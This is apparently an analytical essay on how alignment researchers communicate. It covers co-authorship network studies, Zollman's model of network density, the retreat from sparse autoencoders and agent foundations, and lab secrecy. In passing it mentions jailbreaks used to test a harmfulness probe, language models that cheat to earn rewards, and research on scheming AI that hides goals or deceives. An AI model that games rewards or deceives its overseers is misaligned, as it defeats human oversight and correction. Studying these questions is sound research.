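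The Alignment Forum's founders saw votes as more than a filter, and their FAQ describes "distributed rating of quality" as a kind of peer review. A journal's referees read the whole paper, give reasons and usually write their reports without seeing one another's. A forum voter need not read the whole post or give reasons, and sees the running total before voting. Journals lose the advantage of independent reports when referees learn of earlier decisions. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, a third referee who knows that two journals have already turned a paper down has good reason to lean towards rejection, and the paper may become unpublishable whatever its quality.

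Forum comments are closer to review than votes are. For example, a reader's question led Golechha and colleagues to acknowledge the limits of their data. Later readers can learn how strong the evidence is from such an exchange, but not from a vote total.

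## How connected the alignment research community is

Whether the argument for sparse communication applies to alignment research depends on how many researchers see a given result and how soon, which nobody has measured. Researchers have instead counted coauthorships and citations, and these counts are easy to misread as measurements of communication density.

### What the measures mean

In a co-authorship network, two people are linked if they have written a paper together. Suppose Eve, Finn and Gita wrote a paper at a company, and Hugo, Iris and Jun wrote one at a university. Gita and Hugo also wrote a paper together. The network has seven of its 15 possible links, a density of 47%.

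| Measure | What it describes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A set of people who can all reach one another by following links | All six are in one component |
| Homophily | The share of links that join people of the same type | 6 of 7, or 86% |
| Assortativity | How far homophily exceeds what random pairing would give, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (no links between types) | 0.71 |
| Betweenness | How often a person lies on the shortest path between two others | Gita and Hugo, 6 of 10 pairs each; everyone else, none |

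Assortativity is (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *s* is the share of links within a type and *c* is the share expected by chance. Company and university researchers have the same number of links here, so *c* is 0.5.

The paper by Gita and Hugo connects two groups that would otherwise be separate components, but Eve and Iris still have no direct contact. A single component shows only that a path exists between any two people. A thousand people in a line, each linked only to their neighbours, form one component with a density of 0.2%.

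Large components also form with few links per person. If links fall at random, the share *S* of people in the largest component satisfies *S* = 1 − e^(−*dS*), where *d* is the average number of links per person. An average of about 3.2 links puts 95% of a large population in one component, whether it has two thousand members or two million.

### Two hundred well-known papers

In 2026 Anna Thieser and a fellow doctoral student in the social sciences posted co-authorship networks of AI safety on LessWrong and asked readers to check the data. The data covered 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They gave less weight to links from papers with many authors, so a two-author paper links its authors three times as strongly as a ten-author paper links any two of its authors.

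The network is probably sparse, although over 95% of the authors were in one component. Thieser and her colleague took this as a sign of a generally dense community, but a component of that size needs only about 1,724 of the roughly 1.65 million possible links among the 1,815 authors, or 0.1%. If every paper had 15 authors, the 200 papers together would create at most 21,000 links, a density of 1.3%. A few papers with very long author lists could raise this figure.

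The choice of papers also makes the network look more connected, because well-known papers are more likely to share authors than obscure ones. Thieser and her colleague wanted to capture what practitioners regard as the canon, so they started from landmark papers, followed discussions on LessWrong and elsewhere, and checked the result against four reading lists, including LessWrong's list of its best posts and a Harvard syllabus. The network therefore describes the centre of the field better than its edges.

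Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation, yet they made up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most of them had changed jobs mid-career. Thieser and her colleague conclude that a small group of people who move between universities and companies keeps the network connected.

This is plausible, but part of the pattern comes from the method. Ten percent of 1,815 authors is about 180 people, and they can be 60% of a group only if it has no more than about 300 members, or 17% of all authors. Normally a quarter would be above the 75th percentile. The group is probably smaller because most authors tie at zero. Anyone with a single paper has a betweenness of zero, because their co-authors are already linked to one another. A researcher also usually needs two papers to have two affiliations, so the same people tend to have both two affiliations and a betweenness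 above zero.

The second network links institutions instead of people. Its assortativity was 0.087, close to what chance would produce. For example, if random pairing put 45% of links between institutions of the same type, a score of 0.087 would mean about 50%. So universities, companies and non-profits co-author papers with other types of institution almost as readily as with their own. Thieser and her colleague call the field a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power while staying independent.

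Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contributed the most papers but ranked well below elite universities on eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for institutions whose partners are well connected. Papers written entirely inside one company don't add to its links in this measure, so a company can publish a great deal and still look isolated. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), companies accounted for 255 papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, and academic institutions for 438, after an adjustment for shared authorship. The company share was 37%, compared with 29% for all papers on generative AI. Anyone can read these papers, including those written by companies.

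Readers on LessWrong objected mainly to the choice of papers. One thought 200 was far too few and pointed out that MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, had contributed to about 185 papers alone. Papers from similar fellowships might bring the total to between 400 and 500. Fellowships also recruit mentors from universities and companies, and fellows may list their university instead of the programme. A project that a lab employee supervised could then look like university work, making universities seem more central and labs more isolated than they are. Thieser and her colleague accepted that this might distort their results. They agreed to test a larger collection eventually, but worried that choosing papers by keyword would misrepresent such a fragmented field.

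Another reader suggested adding citations and noted that about 5,000 papers cite one paper in the collection, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Thieser replied that they had seriously considered this but could not find a convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field. Thieser also said that co-authorship is easier to interpret, since a citation can mean approval or criticism. This is a good answer for studying collaboration but a weaker one for studying who has seen a result, because someone who cites a paper to criticise it has seen it too.

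### Safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a much larger collection in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, filtered them by keyword and then with a language model, and kept 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Ethics here covers topics such as bias, fairness and accountability. The 6,442 papers had 20,690 authors, but the network includes only the 4,564 who had written at least two of them.

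Homophily, the share of links within safety or within ethics, was 83.1%. Among safety researchers' links, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and among ethics researchers' links, 68.2% were with other ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most links, homophily rose to 90.7%.

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people who work exclusively on one subject, but it must include people who work on both. They score each paper by the share of its matching keywords that concern safety, and score authors from their papers. An author with only safety papers cannot have co-written a paper with an author who has only ethics papers, because that paper would have to be purely safety and purely ethics. Yet the figures imply that the two groups do collaborate. The three percentages are also consistent only if everyone in the calculation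 counts as either safety or ethics. Presumably mixed authors, who are 51% of the network, were placed on the side their papers lean towards.

This scoring also builds in some homophily, since a joint paper counts towards both authors' scores and makes them more alike. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling removes the connection between authors' labels and their papers, so the comparison cannot correct for the built-in homophily. The division between the two fields is probably real, but 83.1% overstates it.

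The evidence that a few people connect the two fields is even weaker. The top 1% of authors, ranked by number of links, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, and the top 5% lie on 88.1%. (The paper's abstract gives a similar figure for 5% of papers, but the results table counts authors.) When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the shares were 52.9% and 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, so it would appear however the network was divided into two groups.

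Roytburg and Miller also calculated how many pairs of authors can reach each other in a given number of steps, where each step goes from one person to a co-author.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Even within safety, three in five pairs of authors cannot be linked through seven or fewer co-authorship steps. If results spread only between co-authors, most would take years to cross the field, and many would never arrive. Thieser's network is much better connected, probably mainly because a hand-picked canon leaves out many people whom a conference archive includes. Roytburg and Miller classify 9,634 authors as working purely on safety, about 16 times the estimated number of full-time technical safety researchers. Their keywords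 include "robustness" and "explainability", which many people study without any connection to the alignment forums.

After five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to have reached a safety researcher than to have reached another ethics researcher. The separation therefore partly reflects how scattered both fields are.

The same division appears in references. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to read 3,555 papers and found that 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers never refer to the other field. The rest usually refer to it only in passing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also rated how deeply papers engage with the other field, and their ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, which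 is a weaker check than independent rating.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see a possible benefit in the separation between safety and ethics research, because communities that do not merge can follow independent lines of inquiry. They also warn that one field may rediscover ideas that the other already has. The benefit resembles the one in Zollman's model, but there all the researchers work on the same question, and safety and ethics researchers mostly do not. For example, someone studying bias in hiring software does not keep alive a neglected approach to AI scheming. The two fields overlap more in interpretability and in learning human values, where they might act as partly independent teams.

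### What co-authorship leaves out

Conference papers are only part of alignment research. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints on alignment for *Understanding AI alignment research*. Most forum posts had a single author or a team of fewer than five, while some preprints had more than 60 authors. The posts list fewer authors partly because the Forum did not let all users name co-authors until 2019.

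Theoretical work appeared mostly on the Forum and applied work mostly as preprints, so a network of conference papers leaves out much of the theory. Individual writers also mattered more in theoretical work. In the cluster on foundations, five authors wrote up to 45% of the 988 articles, and Stuart Armstrong wrote 154. A co-authorship network has no links for someone who always writes alone, however many people read their work. Kirchner and colleagues collected this data in 2022, when the field was much smaller, so the balance between posts and papers may have changed.

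They also list other ways researchers exchange ideas, including talks, notes shared with a limited group and instant messages. According to Navaie's summary, an ethnography of the field found close-knit networks and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Co-authorship can understate contact, because two friends who tell each other about every experiment may never publish together, and it can overstate contact, because two of a paper's hundred authors may never have spoken.

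Reviews of the published literature have the same gap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier survey, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), covers 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, and they acknowledge that it leaves out the extensive discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

Forum comments are public, so one could build a network of who replies to whom. *lesswrong 260509*, a dataset collected in May 2026, contains 45,933 LessWrong posts and 906,338 comments, and records when each comment was made and which comment it answers. The posts cover every subject on the site, so those about alignment would have to be separated out. The network would still miss most readers. The median post has four comments, and about a quarter have none. In total, 22,139 accounts have ever commented, fewer than the 30,000 subscribers that the mailing list for featured posts had in early 2025.

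A co-authorship network can be sparse even when almost everyone sees almost all the results. If Eve's company publishes a finding and Iris reads it the next morning, they are neighbours in Zollman's sense, although they are three steps apart as co-authors. The reverse can happen inside a lab, where colleagues who have written many papers together may work on projects they cannot discuss with each other.

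### A measurement that would fit the model

Applying Zollman's model to alignment research requires a record of who learns of which result, how soon, and whether it changes what they work on next. To start measuring the first two, a survey could list recent results and ask researchers which ones they knew, when they first heard of them and how. Including a few invented results would show how often people claim to know results they don't. Forum operators could check some answers against their records of who opened which page, and lab employees could answer confidentially about unpublished results.

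The average share of the field that knows a result would then stand in for density. In the model, the two are equal if each researcher produces one result per round. But the average can hide an important difference in how widely each result is known. With three results, for example, the average is about 32% whether 90% of researchers know the first and 2.5% know each of the others, or about 32% know each one.

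| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Average | Chance that a second researcher also knows a result the first one knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One popular result | 90% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 32% | 85% |
| Evenly spread | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% |

Assuming that people learn of results independently, the last column is the sum of the squared shares divided by the sum of the shares. It is closer to what Bala and Goyal meant by local independence. If the popular result is misleading, it misleads almost everybody at once, even though the average researcher knows no more results than in the evenly spread case.

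How connected the community is also depends on how often researchers choose what to work on, because one round of the model corresponds to the time between those choices. A result that takes six months to reach everyone arrives too late for a team that plans a new experiment every month, but in plenty of time for a researcher who reconsiders their research programme every three years. The same community can therefore be sparse for questions about training methods and dense for questions about research programmes, where the model's hard regime fits alignment best.

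The hardest thing to measure is whether a result changes what people work on. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces research directions through a collection of events, and shows that from 2021 to 2024 newer directions such as AI control appeared alongside older ones. Its yearly counts cover only the events its compiler collected, so they don't measure how much work people did or show why a researcher changed direction.

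Even a full record of individual choices would not show whether reading about a topic leads people to work on it, since people who read about interpretability, for example, often already work on it or plan to. A randomized experiment, like the one Muchnik and colleagues ran on votes, could test this. A forum could show a new result prominently to a random half of its users, delay it for the others, and later compare what each group worked on.

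The size of the field would limit this experiment. If 3% of researchers would change topic anyway and seeing a result raised this to 5%, the experiment would need about 1,500 people in each group, by a standard calculation, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is several times the estimated number of technical safety researchers. Researchers could pool many results, or measure something that changes more readily, such as which follow-up experiment people would choose or how likely they think an approach is to work.

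## Whether forums and reading lists have produced premature agreement

Researchers can read the same posts and still disagree, and they can also agree because the evidence is good. A field's agreement is premature only if the answers to four questions are all yes.

1. Do most researchers follow one approach?
2. Did they settle on it before the evidence justified doing so?
3. Have they stopped testing the alternatives?
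4. Did communication bring them together, rather than funding, hiring or better results?

Researchers' choices should be judged by the evidence they had at the time, since any approach that later failed looks foolish in hindsight. Continued testing matters most in Zollman's model, where a group recovers from an unlucky start as long as somebody keeps trying the better method. The remedy for premature agreement depends on its cause. If a large grant drew everyone to one topic, researchers would still apply for it even if they stopped reading each other's posts.

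### Sparse autoencoders

A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts this list into a much longer one with only a few non-zero entries, then rebuilds the original from those few. Interpretability researchers hoped that each entry, or latent, would match a concept a person could name, and many of them worked on the method from about 2023.

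Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers could not check the latents against one. By the end of 2024, few studies had tried the method on a practical task, and the successful ones had each examined a single example.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in the method, then ran such a test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already do something that simpler tools could not. They chose the task of recognising when a user wants something harmful. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others, including unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's rules) and harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as one to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

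The simple baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's state, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single latent failed even on the training data. One that used about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's state also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder discards information the task needs.

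In March 2025 the team announced that it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for now. Its members wrote that their own result would not have been enough to change course, but other projects had also had disappointing results in probing, removing knowledge from a model and steering its behaviour. One of these, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), matched several of the method's apparent successes with simpler tools. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results repeatedly misled the researchers, who had wanted autoencoders to win, until they found a strong simple method to compare with.

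These negative results are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both probing studies. Counting them as separate findings would overstate the evidence, as would separately counting several conclusions drawn from one experiment.

Smith and colleagues report that much of the interpretability community had worked on autoencoders, and they suspected that the field had over-invested. This is an insider's impression, not a count of researchers, and interpretability is only one part of alignment research. Researchers do seem to have committed themselves before they had good evidence, but working on a method doesn't require believing that it works. Smith and colleagues think the investment made most sense while autoencoders might still have transformed the rest of interpretability, and a field has to try a method to find out whether it works.

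Researchers still had alternatives, however. Probes took little compute and were already in common use, so a team that doubted autoencoders could compare the two on its own. A leading team pulled back from autoencoders about two years after they became popular, a fast change of course for a research field.

In Zollman's model, a group makes a lasting mistake only by dropping a good method too early, so the enthusiasm was not the danger. The risk rose after March 2025, when a respected team's retreat could have persuaded everyone else to give up too. Smith and colleagues tried to discourage this, writing that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one and that they would be glad to see others work on the method's known defects.

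Other researchers kept testing sparse autoencoders and found further problems. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an artificial test in which the true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data.

Communication is not the obvious cause of the earlier surge either. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the surge in this kind of interpretability to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models at universities, pointed out in 2024 that students need advisers and funders need people to fund. One organiser of a training programme, replying to Transformer, remembered a rush of interpretability teams in 2021 and attributed it to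 striking articles that OpenAI had promoted on its homepage. These explanations involve communication mostly by companies and funders, and none depends on a forum.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations took longer to decline. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI made this theoretical work its main focus in 2013, moved to more engineering-heavy alignment research in 2017, and put policy and communications first in 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that it made the last change because its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development.

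MIRI then announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team. He said he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding.

Experiments on language models had grown in the meantime. Richard Ngo's retrospective *What just happened?* traces the change to around when OpenAI was founded, and treats Paul Christiano's public writing as the main argument behind it. Christiano thought that people might build human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that researchers should learn to align such a system. Ngo favours agent foundations but accepts that events have borne out the prediction.

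But a correct forecast of how companies will build AI does not show how best to align it. Ngo argues that when Christiano's forecasts came true, people took this as support for OpenAI's research plans in general. He also thinks Christiano's way of dividing up the options left out using a theory of intelligence to align neural networks built without one. If he is right, the evidence justified studying language models but not neglecting theory.

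A reply on LessWrong, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, offers a different explanation, that the field neglected early alignment theorists' methods because they did not yet produce results. It argues that a new framework seldom replaces an old one until somebody finds a test that separates them, as the Michelson–Morley experiment did in physics. The early theorists had arguments but no such test. According to the reply, the field later recovered some of their conclusions by experiment, with evidence from recent language models that cheat to earn rewards.

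Communication did play some part, since Christiano made his case in public posts that many alignment researchers read. Ngo also reports rereading an old post that criticised the alignment community's silence about AI companies and finding that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. Although this is one person's memory of one vote, it is conformity of the kind Weatherall and O'Connor model, and it made an argument less visible for reasons unrelated to its quality.

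Other causes were at least as strong. MIRI says it moved because time was short. Funding also favoured experiments. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, gave MIRI $3.75 million and OpenAI $30 million. If the forums had decided what people worked on, the result should have been different, because the Alignment Forum's recommended reading put *Embedded Agency* first.

| Question | Sparse autoencoders | Agent foundations |
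|---|---|---|
| Do most researchers follow one approach? | Possibly, within interpretability | Most seem to study language models, but in many different ways |
| Did they settle too early? | Probably, though partly as a reasonable gamble | Disputed |
| Have they stopped testing alternatives? | No | Not entirely, but few people remain |
| Did communication cause it? | Partly, alongside company publicity and funding | Partly, alongside funding and short timelines |

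Neither case clearly passes all four tests. The decline of agent foundations comes closer to lasting harm, because a theoretical programme depends on a few specialists and another team cannot revive it with a quick experiment. But the field may have been right to shrink it. A MIRI employee, speaking personally in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, credited the team with much good research whose ideas have become basic to discussions of agency, but further work on the programme could still be a poor use of researchers' time.

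### Courses, canonical posts and starting beliefs

Reading lists may shape what newcomers first believe more than what they learn later. The same few people wrote much of this material. Ngo wrote one of the Alignment Forum's four recommended sequences and, according to AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), also designed the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. The number of newcomers is growing quickly. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, the mentoring programme, rose about twentyfold in three years. If the estimates of 300 technical researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025 are roughly right, at least half of the field arrived in that time.

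A course sets people's prior odds, while a communication network determines which results they use to update those odds. Cutting links therefore doesn't help when a course has already given everyone the same opinion. Suppose ten people finish a course thinking that an approach has a 30% chance of being the better one. In Zollman's model none of them tests it, whether they form a ring or a complete network, so they never find out if they were wrong. If their starting beliefs were independent and random, the chance that all ten would start below 50% would be about one in a thousand.

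Shared enthusiasm has the opposite effect. Suppose a course leaves everyone 90% sure of an approach, and each result points the right way 60% of the time. A group that shares all its results abandons the approach only when failures outnumber successes by six. If the approach is good, the group has about a 9% chance of ever abandoning it, compared with 44% for a group whose most confident member starts at 66%. If the approach is bad, the group needs about 30 results on average to give it up, instead of ten. A course that oversells its subject can make a group less likely to drop a good idea after unlucky results, but slower to drop a bad one.

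It is less certain how strongly real courses shape beliefs. People who enrol may already share the views the course teaches. Reading can also fail to persuade. The LessWrong reply to Ngo argues that the theorists' way of thinking was very hard to pass on without experimental results. Even Ngo, who wrote some of the standard texts, has come to regard the community's strategy as badly mistaken. Organisers could learn more by asking one cohort, before and after a course, how likely they think each approach is to work. If the answers move closer together, the course is producing shared starting beliefs, whether or not the new answers are better.

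### A close-knit community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how these beliefs spread. It traces how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and how forums, career advice, forecasts, papers and prizes then spread those ideas. A notice for a talk by Ahmed at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, describes a culture that fuses its members' moral convictions with their claims to knowledge.

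Forecasts and prizes mainly share conclusions, in the form of a number or a judge's verdict. Career advice affects people earlier, when they choose what to work on. The study gives good reason to think that a shared outlook could spread through these channels, but it describes one community and does not cover parallel ones. It also does not measure how many members hold the same view, or whether they agree more than researchers in other young fields do.

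Transformer's essay on insularity, published in December 2025, makes the stronger claim that groupthink may pass for truth in this community. Funders and researchers live and work close together in a few cities, and many are friends or partners. The essay cites a critique of research on scheming AI systems. The critique points out that a small, overlapping group of people wrote most of the papers and already believed that very capable AI was near. It compares this with the study of ape language 50 years ago, when eager researchers read too much into what the animals did.

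Several readers disagreed. One called the criticism a few years out of date, since programmes now advertise outside the old community and there is a wide range of organisations and research agendas. Another noted that most MATS scholars publish at mainstream conferences, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had a £15 million grant programme that could fund only half of the projects it wanted to. The organiser who remembered the rush into interpretability sided with the essay, saying that the field favours quick progress within the existing paradigm over checking its assumptions. None of these readers surveyed opinion in the field, so their replies are mainly evidence that insiders differ on how much consensus there is.

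Some effective altruists have applied the Zollman effect more loosely, to communication that is too wide. They compare researchers to two palm species on an island, which could adapt to different soils only once they flowered at different times and stopped pollinating each other. They argue that researchers who try to follow every popular topic, partly for fear of seeming ignorant, have less time to develop their own ideas. This is plausible, but the harm here is lost time and specialisation. In Zollman's model, reading takes no time, and the harm comes from evidence that misleads everyone at once. A weekly summary of other people's work would leave researchers more time for their own ideas, but could make it more likely that the same evidence misleads them all.

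### How varied the field still is

Disagreement about fundamentals is easy to find. Hendrycks has called the surge in mechanistic interpretability "misguided", and Ngo thinks most current alignment research is no longer reliably good for the world. Researchers also disagree about how hard alignment is. The reply to Ngo argues that interpretability and AI-assisted oversight would fail at levels seven to ten of a ten-level difficulty scale, so which work looks worthwhile depends on how hard a researcher thinks alignment is.

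*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists dozens of active agendas, which its compilers found by processing every alignment paper on the main preprint server and every post on the Alignment Forum. They spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the topics. They admit that they mostly capture work that is already easy to describe, so they probably miss some of the early, odd ideas that a diverse field needs.

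Counting agendas can overstate diversity too. The review's website defines an agenda loosely, by similar methods, similar aims or shared leaders. Some are small and tightly organised, while "iterative alignment", the gradual adjustment of models through training, is enormous and has no leader. A better measure is the effective number of agendas,

1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … ),

where each *s* is an agenda's share of all researchers. If 600 researchers were spread evenly over 40 agendas, the effective number would be 40. Adding the 500 or so people in the labs' post-training teams as one further agenda reduces it to about 4.7. On that count, two researchers picked at random would have about a one in five chance of working on the same agenda. Whether the field looks diverse thus depends heavily on whether those 500 people count as alignment researchers.

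The agendas are also unevenly spread across problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* connects 24 agendas with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six with corrigibility (getting a system to accept correction or shutdown). This may only reflect how many ways there are to approach each problem. The list of problems also comes from one school of thought.

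Different methods can also rest on the same assumptions. Researchers who use inoculation prompting ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it does not learn to misbehave more widely. Steering changes a model's internal state while it runs, without changing its weights. The review gives both the same list of assumptions, word for word, including that progress will be fairly smooth, that models will not develop hidden goals of their own and that a model will find it hard to deceive people on its first attempt. If one of these is false, both methods could fail for the same reason, even if the two groups work independently. The reviewers wrote the list, though, and the researchers might reject parts of it.

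## Whether lab confidentiality works as a sparse network

Frontier labs keep some of their research private, so they might provide the independence that shared forums and reading lists take away. A lab can't be discouraged by an unlucky result it never hears about. But secrecy can produce several kinds of communication network, and it helps only if it produces the right kind.

### Four structures that secrecy can produce

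| Structure | What it looks like among labs | What follows if one group wrongly gives up a good approach |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse but connected | Each lab shares its results with one or two others | Results from groups that kept testing reach it in time |
| Fully disconnected | No lab learns anything from another | It stays wrong unless it tries again by itself |
| Dense clusters with few bridges | Colleagues share everything, and a few people or papers carry results between labs | It recovers if a bridge carries results, but perhaps not if the bridge carries only verdicts |
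| One-way flow | Labs read public work and publish little | A lab can learn from public researchers, but they cannot learn from the lab |

Zollman's result applies to networks that are sparse but connected. News travels slowly around his ring, but every finding can eventually influence everyone. His result does not support full disconnection, and simulated networks that broke into pieces did badly.

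Dense clusters with few links between them fall between a complete network and a ring. Bala and Goyal's idea of local independence gives a rough measure of how much protection they offer. If 60 researchers work in six labs of ten, where everyone in a lab sees everyone else's results and a single link joins each lab to the next, then six people, one from each lab, can have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. A ring of 60 has room for 20 such people, and a complete network for one. If each of these people has at least a one in three chance of never abandoning a good approach, the chance that the whole community abandons it is at most 67% in the complete network, 9% with the six labs and 0.03% on the ring. These upper bounds are crude, since a group of 60 usually includes somebody much more confident than that. They still suggest that labs could provide a good part of a ring's protection, as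 long as the links between them stay open. If those links close, each lab faces its own risk and one lab's success doesn't help the rest.

When labs read public research but don't publish their own, the independence belongs mostly to researchers outside the labs, who are less able to use it because they have the least access to the most capable models. A lab's bad luck in private experiments doesn't affect public researchers. But if public researchers give up on an approach after a run of bad luck, the labs have read the same discouraging results. If a lab carries on anyway, finds that the approach works and doesn't publish, the public field stays wrong.

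### Two sealed labs

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Two sealed labs each settle on the right approach with probability 0.8, independently of each other.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both labs right | 64% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% |
| Both wrong | 4% |

At least one lab is right 96% of the time, but this is a weaker argument for secrecy than it sounds. The labs disagree 32% of the time, and without a later link neither finds out. An outsider who had to trust one lab without knowing which was right would still be right only 80% of the time.

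Two labs that share everything would instead reach a common answer, which is also right 80% of the time. If only one lab needs to find the right approach, the sealed labs do better, succeeding 96% of the time rather than 80%. If every lab has to be right, because one misaligned system from either could do the damage, the sealed labs do worse, succeeding 64% of the time rather than 80%. With five sealed labs, at least one is right 99.97% of the time, but all five are right only 33% of the time.

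A later link can rescue the sealed labs. Suppose that when they finally compare notes, a share *r* of their disagreements ends with both adopting the right approach. Both then end up right with probability

0.64 + 0.32*r*,

which is more than 0.8 whenever *r* is above one half. In Zollman's model *r* would be close to 1, because the lab that kept testing the better method has a long record of good results and the lab that gave up has only a short record of bad ones. If the labs exchange nothing but verdicts, neither has much reason to trust the other's, and *r* may be no better than a coin toss.

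The figure of 0.8 is close to what the model gives for a small group. On a hard question, the limit on failure described earlier is about 23% for five researchers who share everything and about 11% for ten. Two sealed groups of five would both fail between 5% and 6% of the time. Keeping ten people in two separate groups and then connecting them therefore roughly halves the limit on their risk, but there is no gain if the groups are never connected.

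### Whether the labs are really independent

In the example, the labs' errors were independent. Let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 0 in that case and 1 if the labs are always right or wrong together. The chance that at least one lab is right is then 0.96 − 0.16ρ, and the chance that they disagree is 0.32(1 − ρ).

| Correlation between the labs' errors | At least one right | Labs disagree |
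|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 16% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% |

Nobody has measured ρ for real labs, but it is surely above zero. The labs hire from one another, and Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. The labs look insular in the field's co-authorship network, but people who change jobs keep it connected. Staff at different labs read the same public papers, and some took the same courses, so they may share starting beliefs.

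Their methods also overlap. According to Anthropic, its own researchers use methods such as Constitutional AI, while OpenAI uses one called deliberative alignment. Both depend on written principles for how a model should behave. A joint paper by participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, tested such principles with over 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between them. It found that the principles can be contradictory or ambiguous, which, if it is a serious weakness, affects both labs.

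The same study found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI respond very differently to many of the scenarios. But models from the same company also differed from one another, so differences in behaviour are a poor guide to whether two labs think differently.

The labs are probably most independent in the details they guard most closely. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, gave OpenAI no credit in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* for explaining how it acquires training data. Such details matter, since emergent misalignment depended heavily on the training data, but they matter less than the choice of a research programme, and labs discuss their programmes in public.

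### What the labs hold back, and why

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication, and DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the papers on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Some papers never came out, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

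According to the blogger Joshua Berkowitz, DeepMind replied that the rules prevent wasted effort by telling researchers early on what they can publish, and that the lab still publishes hundreds of papers a year. All these accounts go back to one newspaper article, so they count as one piece of evidence. The reported rules also target work that could help competitors, which may not include much alignment research. Days before the article appeared, DeepMind's interpretability team had published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders.

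AI labs have sometimes published safety documents late. Fortune (2025) reported that by early April 2025 Google had not published a model card (a document describing a model's tests and limits) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that OpenAI had published the equivalent for its Deep Research tool weeks after the tool's release.

Sparse communication might help in the hard regime, and the choice of a research programme best fits that regime. Researchers may revisit that choice only every few years, so a six-month embargo provides almost no useful sparsity.

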